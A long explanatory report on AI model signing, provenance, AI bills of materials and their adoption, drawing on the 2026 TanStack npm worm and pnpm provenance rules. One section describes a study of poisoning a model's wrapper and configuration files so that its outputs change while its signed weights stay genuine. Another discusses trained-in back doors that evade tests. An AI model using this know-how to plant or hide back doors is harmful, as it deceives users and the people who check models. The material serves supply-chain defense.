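In their memo, Friedman and Leiserson argue that AI bills of materials need agreement on their contents more than they need new technology. The SPDX and CycloneDX formats can already hold much of the information, and several companies and at least two open-source projects offer tools that produce the bills. Friedman and Leiserson also know of more than one major contractor that claims to keep such bills internally.

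Better provenance could increase the supply of bills of materials. Maruseac hopes to feed signed records into GUAC, an OpenSSF project that maps how pieces of software depend on one another, and have it generate the bills automatically. Today companies may have to reconstruct a model's history from spreadsheets. If a bill were generated from the training platform's records, more of its contents would be observed rather than merely asserted.

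Regulators and large customers could create demand, but Friedman and Leiserson think it would be a mistake to require the bills before people agree on their contents. Each buyer might ask for something different, which would raise costs and encourage suppliers to oppose the whole idea. But without any prospect of a requirement, companies could dismiss work on a specification as an academic exercise.

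They propose doing both in stages. Buyers would first require suppliers to keep an internal inventory of models, datasets and software and answer questions about it. The payment card industry already has a similar rule for software. For example, a European customer could ask a supplier to attest that its training data came from places with data protection laws, without seeing the list of datasets. Meanwhile, a group of companies, researchers and officials would agree on the minimum contents of a bill.

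The memo's model legislation gives officials 540 days to settle those contents and another 180 days to begin changing the rules for government contracts. Even on schedule, a requirement would take almost two years to reach those contracts. Until then, customers would depend on the supplier's word that its inventory exists and is adequate. Friedman and Leiserson recognise this risk and suggest that contract law and penalties for false claims would help control it.

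Their case rests mainly on experience with ordinary software. Friedman led the US government's work on software bills of materials for years. The memo cites more than 24 products at a government showcase in 2024 and 88 related standards and regulations by June 2026. These figures show that a market and a body of rules developed, but they don't measure how much security improved. The memo says that the data in AI bills won't improve customers' security much until customers use it to respond to new risks.

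The model legislation also suggests recording a digest for each model and dataset, but doesn't require anyone to sign the bill. A supplier could meet the requirement and still fail rule 4 of Marlow's policy, which accepts only bills signed by Calder.

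## Attacks and changes that valid signatures did not catch, 2026

Marlow, the fictional bank, accepts a model if the right parties have signed the right claims about it. In May 2026, a worm (a self-spreading program) published JavaScript packages that would have passed a similar check. In August, a study examined another gap, which arises when a developer signs a model's weights but not the other files that affect what users see.

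### How an outsider published through TanStack's pipeline

TanStack is an open-source project that makes JavaScript libraries for web applications. One of its packages has more than 12 million downloads a week, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*. On 11 May 2026, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm. The attacker did not steal an npm token or change the project's release workflow, the script that builds and publishes its packages, according to TanStack's post-mortem, reproduced in traeai's *Postmortem*.

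The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code, as anyone can on GitHub. An automated job ran the proposed code to measure its effect on package size before any maintainer had approved it. The code planted altered files in a cache that the release workflow also used, and the attacker then withdrew the proposal. Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer merged somebody else's harmless change, which started the release workflow. The workflow loaded the planted files, and their malicious code took the workflow's short-lived login token and used it to publish directly to npm.

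The malware stole credentials from a victim's computer and infected other packages that the victim could publish. Within 48 hours, the campaign had reached 172 packages and 403 malicious versions on npm and PyPI, according to a count in VentureBeat.

Several of the packages listed in *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026) are for machine learning. On PyPI they included `mistralai`, a library for using the models of the French company Mistral, and `guardrails-ai`, which checks the output of language models. On npm they included three Mistral libraries, along with `ml-toolkit-ts` and two packages related to it. Mistral (2026) found that a developer's infected device was involved but that the company's infrastructure was unaffected. Mistral's npm releases did not work because they referred to a missing file. These packages are software libraries, not models, but a library that a training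 job loads can change the weights before anyone signs them.

### What the provenance said

The malicious TanStack packages carried valid provenance. In the example that Kurmi reproduces, the main fields were:

```
repository:  TanStack/router
workflow:    release.yml, on the main branch
builder:     a GitHub-hosted machine
run:         25691781302, attempt 1
```

All of this was true, but it would naturally lead a reader to the false conclusion that TanStack's normal release process had published the package. The project's tests had failed, so the workflow had skipped its own publishing step.

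Kurmi, of the security company StepSecurity, described the provenance as SLSA Build Level 3 and the attack as the first documented npm worm to produce malicious packages with valid attestations. News reports repeated the Build Level 3 label, but SLSA (2026) disputes it. npm's built-in provenance meets only Build L2, which does not require the platform to isolate builds. Build L3 requires isolation and specifically forbids one build from planting files in another's cache, so a platform that met it would have blocked this attack. SLSA has an interest in defending its specification, but isolation was part of Build L3 long before the attack. Consumers therefore need to know which level a build platform meets, because valid provenance does not establish that.

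SLSA also calls the attestations a record of what the platform observed. Kurmi's analysis suggests they guarantee less than that, because the malware contained code to request a signing certificate and write provenance itself. The provenance fields were accurate in this case, but the attacker's code may have supplied them.

### Checks that would have helped

| Check | Effect on the TanStack attack |
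|---|---|
| Compare the repository, workflow and builder with the expected ones | None: all three were correct |
| Require a second person to review source changes | None: the malicious code never entered the main branch |
| Check whether the release run succeeded | An alarm, because both runs failed |
| Compare the package with its previous version | An alarm, because a large undeclared file had appeared |
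| Rebuild the package from source on a separate system | A mismatch, if the build is reproducible |
| Wait several days before installing a new version | Protection, because researchers found the attack the same evening |
| Use a build platform that meets Build L3 | Prevention, because the release could not have loaded the planted files |

An alert for packages published by failed runs could have revealed the attack within minutes, according to SLSA, but standard verification tools do not check a run's status. The alert would also have worked only because the run failed. TanStack acknowledges in its post-mortem that the attacker happened to break the tests, and that a more careful one could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

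The packages also contained clues that did not depend on the tests. Kurmi compared one package with its clean predecessor and found that its unpacked size had grown from 0.87 MB to 3.2 MB, mostly because of a file outside the package's declared folders. VentureBeat reports that a scanner from the security company Socket flagged all 84 versions within six minutes, but does not give a false-alarm rate. It also recommends setting npm to refuse versions less than seven days old. That works only if other people examine new releases in the meantime, and it also delays urgent fixes.

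Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs told VentureBeat that projects should let only a specific workflow on a specific branch publish, and called this a one-line fix. That restriction would not have stopped this attack, because the malicious uploads used the permission that npm had granted to TanStack's release workflow on its main branch, and the attacker's code was already running inside that workflow. VentureBeat notes this in its own list of controls and proposes a fuller remedy, in which only a separate publishing job can get the token and that job never loads a shared cache.

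TanStack learned of the attack from an outside researcher at about 19:50. It had no alerts on its own releases and did not require manual approval for each one. The project is considering adding that requirement, or a check that the upload came from the expected workflow step.

### A study of signing only the weights

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) studies an attacker who leaves the model's weights unchanged. A deployed model usually runs inside a *wrapper*, code that prepares the prompt and may edit the response before the user sees it. Configuration files hold its settings. In the study's scenario, a malicious developer pairs a genuine model with an altered wrapper and configuration file, then uploads the bundle to a public site. Users download it, believing it is an official release.

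The altered wrapper changes responses only if it contains a hidden marker and the configuration file contains matching values. Someone who inspects either file alone may see nothing wrong. The attack also requires a secret key on the machine that runs the wrapper, which would make it harder to carry out against a stranger.

The team tested the attack on fifteen models that handle text or images, using harmless changes such as an added banner. They measured *payload success*, the share of responses in which the change was still visible after formatting and any filtering. The table gives the results for the five main models.

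| Model | No defence | Partial signing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.94 | 0.82 |

Under partial signing, the developer signs items such as the weights or a software package but not the wrapper or configuration file. The other ten models scored between 0.73 and 0.81 in this setting.

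A signature on the weights has no effect on what a separate wrapper does, so the lower figures are not evidence of partial protection. Arif and colleagues also classify partial signing as failing to block the attack. They attribute scores below 1.00 to formatting, parsing and filtering, but those factors do not explain why signing would lower the scores.

Benchmark scores hardly changed. On SST-2, which tests whether a model can classify text as positive or negative, accuracy fell only from 91.3 to 90.8 per cent because the scoring program ignored the banner. A testing company could therefore sign a correct score for the altered bundle and miss the problem.

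If the developer instead signs the weights, wrapper and configuration file together, and the user verifies them all when the model runs, the attack is impossible "by construction". This conclusion follows from how signatures work rather than from a measurement, and it assumes that the signer is honest and that the user checks the signer's name. Otherwise, the attacker could sign the whole altered bundle. Arif and colleagues recognise the same limit in their own defensive tool, which compares the running wrapper with a trusted digest. If the trusted version is malicious, the tool accepts it.

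An OMS manifest covers a wrapper stored in the model's folder, unless the signer excluded it. But Calder would probably keep its wrapper with the rest of its customer-service software. Fenwick cannot sign code that Calder writes, so Calder has to sign its own application, sign it again after every edit, and verify it alongside the model. Arif and colleagues say that public releases rarely have such complete signatures, because developers treat templates and configuration files as files they can keep changing.

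### What each level cannot detect

The table applies CoSAI's three maturity levels to failures like these. It assumes that consumers check for the expected signer at every level.

| Failure | Level 1: artifact integrity | Level 2: lineage | Level 3: attestations with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker alters the model before signing | Not detected | Detected only if the change was to a parent or dataset that its own maker had signed | Detected if a separate party had already attested to the unaltered model |
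| A harmful file sits outside the manifest | Not detected | Not detected | Detected only if the policy bars the program from loading unlisted files |
| An attacker takes over the signer's account | Not detected | Not detected, because the attacker can sign a false lineage | Detected if the policy needs a claim that the attacker cannot obtain |
| The provenance is true but the process was compromised | No provenance to check | Not detected | Detected only if the policy looks for signs of the compromise, such as a failed run |
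| The signer trains in a back door | Not detected | Not detected | Detected only if a test happens to trigger it |

Level 3 helps most against a stolen account. Suppose a thief takes over Calder's account and signs an altered model with a matching bill of materials. Marlow's policy would still block the model, because Northgate's test result is for the original digest. The thief could send the altered model to Northgate for a new test, but that would take time and might attract attention. A back door that responds only to a rare phrase would probably not affect the score, and if the model passed, that rule would no longer block it.

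An attack is harder to catch when the provenance is accurate. An attacker might plant an altered training library in a cache that Calder's platform shares between jobs, and the library might add a back door to the weights. The provenance would still name the right platform, base model, dataset and settings. Marlow could require a platform that meets Build L3, which would rule out the shared cache, but that would not help if Calder had installed the same altered library from its usual supplier. Marlow would then need to know which version of the library was bad and check the provenance for its digest.

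If Fenwick deliberately trains a back door into its base model, all its statements about files, parents and datasets can still be true. Calder's lineage record would lead customers back to Fenwick's valid signature, which might make them trust the model more. Rebuilding a file can expose a dishonest quantizer, but nobody can easily rebuild a large base model. Customers therefore have to rely on independent tests, which cover only the inputs that the testers try.

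### The case for signing anyway

According to SLSA, provenance still blocks many attackers because, even at Build L2, someone who publishes an impostor package cannot produce provenance from a repository they do not control. Version 2.4.6 of `mistralai`, part of the same worm attack, is an example. GitLab's *Malicious dropper in mistralai 2.4.6 PyPI package* (2026) reports that this version had no matching commit, tag or release run and that the upload bypassed Mistral's usual pipeline. If Mistral's ordinary releases carried attestations, a user who required one could have rejected this version.

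Chainguard's *Proven, not promised* makes a similar argument for Build L3, which the company advertises for its own containers. Under Build L3, an attacker who compromises a build job can do less with it, so fewer parties can attack without leaving a mismatch for verifiers to find. For Fenwick's model, checking a signature just before loading rules out such attacks by the hub, the network and Calder's storage staff.

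The remaining group can still be large. TanStack's attacker was a stranger who needed only to propose a change to public code. Build L3 would have blocked that route but would also have moved trust to the build platform. According to SLSA, developers on GitHub currently reach L3 by using a shared workflow, so they must trust whoever controls that workflow.

Signing also helps people trace a bad release. The TanStack provenance recorded the exact run of the hijacked pipeline, which showed investigators where to look but not who the attacker was. By 21:30, a little over two hours after the first upload, TanStack had found the job that let the attacker in, though it is unclear how much the provenance helped.

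Run numbers and digests can also speed up a recall. A registry could search for everything a compromised run had published, and Calder's customers could search their records for a withdrawn parent's digest. In TanStack's case, the main delay was in removing the bad versions. The project had identified all 84 by about 21:00, but npm does not let maintainers withdraw a package that other packages depend on. TanStack could only mark most of the versions as deprecated, and people could still install them until npm's staff removed them.

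## How adopters have introduced signing, and whether strict requirements stall it

By late 2026 several large publishers had begun to sign their models. Their signatures cover a model's files, which is level 1 of CoSAI's scheme, and users still have to do most of the checking themselves. Buyers and regulators who want more can ask for signatures first and further evidence later, or demand level 3 from the start.

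### Who signs models

NVIDIA was the first large publisher to sign its models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. It signs each model just before publication, which spares the training teams extra work but does not detect earlier tampering. In CoSAI's paper, NVIDIA calls the change to its publishing system "seamless", but gives no figures for cost or staff time.

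NVIDIA is more cautious in a white paper, where it says it has "started signing" models in the catalogue and hopes to sign all of them eventually. The white paper may be older, or NVIDIA may be counting models that other companies publish there.

NVIDIA's announcement shows the catalogue's "Signed" badge on a copy of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. The signature proves that NVIDIA published this copy. A user would need a signature from Meta to confirm that Meta released the same files.

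Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, has been building signing into its upload process. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which people upload models as usual and Kaggle vouches for their identity. Kaggle then signs the model through Sigstore and stores the signature beside it. It also verifies the signature and displays the result. Kaggle's access controls determine who may sign for an organisation.

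A year later Mihai Maruseac, who leads the model-signing work, told OpenSSF that Kaggle's upload software generated signatures and its servers checked them, though he described this as work in progress. Under this design, uploaders have to do almost nothing. However, an intruder who controlled Kaggle's identity service could sign as any user, so these signatures protect less well against a compromised hub than signatures based on an outside login.

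OpenSSF reported in early 2026 that IBM and Cohere had adopted OMS around the time of CoSAI's paper, but it did not describe what Cohere had done. IBM signs its Granite models through its own login service. It calls the feature experimental and warns that future changes may break it.

Hugging Face still documents only GPG signatures on commits. In June 2026, according to its *Changelog*, it began letting automated systems publish models by proving their identity for each upload instead of storing a token, as in Trusted Publishing on PyPI. Keyless signing relies on the same kind of identity, so Hugging Face now has one of the parts it would need to sign models automatically, though the announcement does not mention automatic signing.

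### Who checks the signatures

NVIDIA sells ready-made containers, called NIM, that download and run models. The containers automatically check each file against a checksum but don't verify the model's signature. NVIDIA's instructions for verifying it by hand are long. The user has to find the 64-character identifier of the model's configuration, look up the matching catalogue version in a file inside the container, and download the model, signature and certificate separately before running the verification command.

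Maruseac told OpenSSF in July 2026 that he hoped frameworks that load models, such as PyTorch and JAX, might one day verify a model and refuse to load it if the check failed. He also hoped to add verification to tools like Ollama, which downloads a model in the background the first time a user's script needs it.

None of these publishers reports how many users verify its signatures. In the straw poll of Java developers, few said they checked signatures, which suggests that few users do so wherever checking takes a separate step.

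### A rollout for 200 models

Suppose Calder has grown and now runs 200 models, many adapted from other companies' base models. It wants to reach level 3 without interrupting its service. The table shows one possible plan. The thresholds are invented, and Calder would adjust them to its own risks.

| Step | Tool | Main cost | Exit test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sign at publication | model-signing, run by the release system | A few days of setup | For a month, every new release verifies on a clean machine |
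| 2. Verify, but only warn | model-signing, run by the script that loads models | Hashing at each load, and staff time to investigate warnings | For a month, staff can explain every warning, and sound models cause fewer than 1 in 100 |
| 3. Block unsigned models in production | The same script, set to stop on failure | Delayed launches, and someone on call to grant exemptions | A planted unsigned model fails to start, and each exemption names one digest and an expiry date |
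| 4. Record parents | SLSA provenance from the training platform, and a CycloneDX inventory | Changes to training jobs, and research into older models | Given a parent's digest, staff can list its recorded descendants within an hour |
| 5. Add attestations | Scanners and test programs, with results signed through Sigstore | New tests for every version | Every production model has a current scan and test result |
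| 6. Enforce the full policy | An admission controller such as Kyverno, or Calder's own program | Maintaining rules and reviewing exemptions | A planted model with a valid signature but no test result fails to start |

Computing time is a small part of the effort. Based on Sigstore's early timings, if each model takes up 14 GB, Calder could sign all 200 in about seven minutes on a 48-processor machine, or in just under seven hours on a two-processor one. Calder can also start with the company certificate it already has and decide later whether to use Sigstore.

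The second step reveals harmless problems, such as stray notes in a model's folder, before they can block anything. Calder should set an end date for this step before it starts, because warnings that never lead to a block are easy to ignore.

Before the third step, Calder must decide how to handle outside models that nobody has signed. It could scan each one and sign its own copy, using an identity reserved for this purpose. The signature would mean that Calder had examined and admitted the files, and the separate identity would keep anyone from mistaking it for the maker's signature.

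The fourth step is hardest for older models, because people may not remember which datasets went into them. The inventory should mark those gaps. Calder could also do the fifth step before the fourth.

An engineer, Mikhalev (2026), has shown that existing tools can handle a rule like the one in the last step. *AI-BOM at Admission* describes a Kubernetes cluster that refused a signed model because of the licence in its bill of materials. The test used CycloneDX for the inventory, Kyverno for the policy and Sigstore's cosign tool. A licence is a simple field to check, so the test is only weak evidence of how well a policy would work with training records or evaluation results.

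### Why demanding level 3 at once might stall adoption

Suppose Marlow, the bank, tells every supplier to reach level 3 by next month. CoSAI favours stages because companies have to balance security against limited resources, but it does not claim that skipping stages would stall adoption. That is an inference, drawn partly from experience with ordinary software.

Some suppliers could not comply with a strict requirement. Calder can't sign on behalf of a parent model's maker, and CoSAI expects gaps of this kind. Attestations are also rare among ordinary packages. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in each of four registries (npm, PyPI, RubyGems and Rust's crates.io), only 2.0 to 6.6 per cent of packages had one for their latest release. A buyer that required attestations for everything would have to reject more than 93 per cent of the packages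 in each registry.

Missing records are also hard to recreate. Solarin and colleagues tried to rebuild 34,005 packages automatically from public information, and the most common obstacle was finding the exact version of the source code. Depending on the registry, between 14.7 and 42.4 per cent of all packages did not list a valid address for their code. The study did not cover models, but training records are probably even harder to recover because they cannot be read from the weights.

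A supplier that built a complete level 3 system today might also have to rebuild part of it, because version 2 of OMS is unfinished. OMS has already changed its format once, which caused trouble for early adopters. File signatures carry less risk, because version 2 is meant to accept existing ones.

Maruseac told OpenSSF that OMS's support for traditional keys was a "stopgap" for companies that want to start signing models without moving to Sigstore at the same time. OMS's designers therefore assumed that asking for both changes at once would put companies off, but they have published no test of this.

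### What a strict rule did to software installs

The best measurements of false blocks come from pnpm, a program that installs JavaScript packages. In November 2025 it introduced an optional rule that blocks any release with weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier release of the same package. Publication through a trusted automated system is the strongest evidence, followed by provenance alone, then no evidence. The rule is meant to catch attackers who steal a maintainer's password and publish by hand.

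*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reports a test of installing the latest versions of 1,997 npm packages with the rule turned on. The rule blocked 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages (1.6 per cent) and 76 of 997 recently updated ones (7.6 per cent). Most of the blocked packages did not break the rule themselves but depended on a release that did.

A single security fix caused 14 of the 16 failures among popular packages. In 2023 the maintainers of *semver*, a library with about a billion downloads a week, fixed a flaw in their current version and published it with provenance. A maintainer then applied the fix to an older version by hand and published that release, 6.3.1, without provenance. The rule treats 6.3.1 as a possible takeover, so it stops users from installing the fix.

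Many users respond by making exceptions. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public code repositories that had turned the rule on, and 37.1 per cent of them exempted at least one release. Most named an exact version, and 994 named *semver* 6.3.1. Exempting an exact version does little harm, because the rule still applies to every other release. But 290 repositories exempted whole packages. For example, a project that exempted all of *axios* to admit one genuine release would also have admitted a malicious one that an attacker published in March 2026.

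Exempting releases more than 30 days old from the rule removed many of the false blocks. When Santos-Grueiro configured pnpm this way, every popular package installed, and failures among recently updated packages fell from 77 (one more than in the first test) to 19. However, the rule no longer checks a malicious release that has gone unnoticed for a month.

The rule also flagged only 17 of the 41 malicious releases in 12 stolen-credential attacks that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed. The attackers could have got 15 of those 17 past it by adding evidence of their own. Waiting one day before installing any new release would have kept out 36 of the 41.

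These results support the argument about false blocks and exemptions, but they do not show that strict rules stall adoption. Nearly two-thirds of the repositories used the rule without any exemption. The sample also leaves out projects that tried the rule and gave up, which would show stalling. The pnpm rule is also much less strict than Marlow's demand, because it accepts packages that have never had provenance.

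### What practitioners say about adopting signing

Kalu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing*, interviewed 17 security practitioners from 13 companies about Sigstore. Thirteen of the practitioners worked at organisations that used it, and six of those organisations had not signed anything before. Eight people praised how easy it was to use. The others' reasons for choosing it included short-lived keys and signers' ability to use their existing accounts.

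Most of the complaints came from trying to use Sigstore inside a large company. Five interviewees said the public transparency log did not suit private work, three had trouble on networks cut off from the internet, and four ran into limits on how many signatures the public service would make. A company can avoid some of these problems by running its own Sigstore service, but only two interviewees had managed to set one up.

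The four who did not use Sigstore gave reasons that better software would only partly address. Two used tools their companies had built and worried about the security risk of depending on an outside one. A third worked for a company that already owned a signing tool. The fourth used PGP and had doubts about Sigstore's privacy and its maintainers. Kalu and colleagues also found that companies changed tools slowly and that some kept PGP running while they switched. This supports OMS's decision to accept existing keys.

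Requirements helped in some cases. Two interviewees said that security standards had led their organisations to switch to Sigstore, and two others mentioned regulation. One said that standards had persuaded colleagues to act and that, once the requirements were in place, "it just sped up the process". The interviews contain evidence that company constraints slow the change, but also that outside requirements can overcome some of the reluctance.

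The sample leans towards enthusiasts. The researchers first recruited organisers of a cloud-software conference who also helped to run in-toto, then recruited through personal contacts. Several interviewees had worked on Sigstore, which one of the paper's authors, Santiago Torres-Arias, helped to create. A follow-up survey produced only seven usable responses in five months. *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security* (2024) reports that the 18 practitioners it covers disagreed about how much signing matters. It may draw on some of the same interviews, so it may not be independent evidence.

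*Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) cites a study of 1,523 GitHub issues that found the main obstacles to adopting SLSA were complicated implementation and unclear communication. A company that went straight to level 3 would face these problems as well as those specific to models.

### How far optional attestations have spread

Npm and PyPI introduced attestations without requiring them. In April 2023, npm made provenance available as an opt-in feature, only for packages built from public code on certain hosted services. Since July 2025, it has generated provenance by default for maintainers who use trusted publishing. PyPI's standard publishing tool for GitHub also creates attestations by default for projects that use trusted publishing, as Nesbitt explains.

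Estimates of the uptake vary widely because researchers counted different packages.

| Packages counted | Share with attestations or provenance |
|---|---|
| All packages in four registries, latest release only | 2.0 to 6.6%, depending on the registry |
| Randomly chosen npm packages with regular releases, any release | 25.9% |
| Popular npm packages with regular releases, any release | 51.4% |

The first row comes from Solarin and colleagues and includes packages that nobody has updated for years. The other two come from Santos-Grueiro, who counted only packages with at least four releases in about two and a half years. Among those, an optional feature reached half of the popular packages in little more than three years. PGP signing on PyPI stayed far below that. The measures are too different for an exact comparison, but the gap is large enough to suggest that automatic signing appeals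 to many maintainers who would never have managed a key.

Maintainers also tend to keep publishing provenance or attestations once they start. Santos-Grueiro examined 188 npm and PyPI packages that had published a stable release with provenance or an attestation, and only 19 later published a stable release without either. Automation probably explains much of this, since a maintainer would have to make an extra effort to publish by hand.

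Even so, half of the popular npm packages in the sample had no provenance. If Marlow had required provenance for every package, its developers would have had to give up many tools they use every day.

### The case for a mandate

Supporters of a mandate can point to Maven Central, which had far more signatures in the four-registry study than any registry where signing was optional. A mandate also reaches people who would not sign voluntarily, whose work may most need checking.

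Solarin and colleagues provide some evidence of this. Their software rebuilt and verified attested packages much more often than other packages, but most of the difference remained when the software ignored the attestations. Projects that adopted attestations already had more reliable build practices, which accounted for a gap of 16.5 to 39.9 percentage points, while the information in the attestations never added more than 3.6 points. Voluntary signing had mainly attracted projects that were easy to verify anyway.

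Waiting for volunteers is also slow because signing seldom has a visible benefit. *Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes several conversations with people who asked what a signature would add to their existing checks. Nesbitt concedes that on an ordinary day signing adds a little computing and configuration work and not much else that anyone can see. The benefit comes when somebody compromises a build server or replaces a file, and signing must already be in place by then.

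A staged plan may therefore never get past its first stage. NVIDIA and IBM tell users how to verify a model's files and signer, but not how to check its parents or test results. Something similar has happened on PyPI, where the default made attestations common but also determined how much they contain. Nesbitt looked up a recent release of pip, PyPI's own installer, and found one attestation, which records the system that uploaded the file. It doesn't include SLSA provenance, which would also record how that system built the file.

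Basic signatures can also give false comfort. OpenSSF's *Clearer Security Signals* (2026) reports on interviews with maintainers, researchers and people who use packages. They could not tell from a status indicator alone what it proved, and most cared more about whether a package was useful than whether it was secure. NVIDIA's "Signed" badge and the one planned at Kaggle could therefore lead users to think that somebody had found the model safe.

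PyPI redesigned its pages in November 2026 in response to this research. PyPI (2026) now explains that a release with "no provenance" is not necessarily malicious, and it warns users if a project's provenance changes or disappears. It does not block such releases, because many of these changes have innocent causes. The label "full provenance" could still mislead people, because it means only that every file has some kind of attestation. A release like pip's can get the label without any record of the build.

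In December 2024, an attacker published malicious releases of Ultralytics, a computer-vision library. The first came through the project's own publishing system with valid attestations, according to Nesbitt. The attacker uploaded later ones with a stolen token, and these had no attestations. The difference helped investigators separate the two parts of the attack, but users who relied on an attestation badge, even an accurate one, would have trusted the first releases.

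Maven succeeded in requiring file signatures, which each maintainer can make alone, while the evidence that strict requirements stall adoption comes from rules that depend on other people's records or on how a package was published. Marlow could reasonably require a level 1 signature soon, if suppliers have a tool that makes one automatically, and set later dates for lineage and test results. Fixed dates would also address the worry that suppliers will stop at level 1. Nobody has tested this combination on models, and Maven's experience suggests that Marlow would have to check the signatures itself to get much from them.

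### What laws and buyers ask for

Most of the legal pressure so far comes from rules about software in general. The regulation people mentioned to Kalu and colleagues, US Executive Order 14028, followed the SolarWinds attack. It called for guidance on secure software for the federal government, including records of where components come from.

In Europe, the Cyber Resilience Act requires companies that sell products with digital components to exercise due diligence. OpenSSF (2026) presents attestations as a way to support that work. OpenSSF's *From Sigstore to CRA Readiness* (2026) describes how Sylva, an open-source project, uses Sigstore and SLSA as it prepares for the act. Using attestations as evidence of due diligence is different from being legally required to publish them. Both the act and the executive order predate CoSAI's maturity levels.

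The G7's guidelines on AI bills of materials are more specific to models, but they are voluntary. Friedman and Leiserson's model legislation, which would eventually bring AI bills of materials into US government contracts, is only a proposal. For now, a buyer like Marlow has to write its own requirements into its contracts. It should name the signatures and attestations it wants and when each is due, rather than just ask for "level 3".
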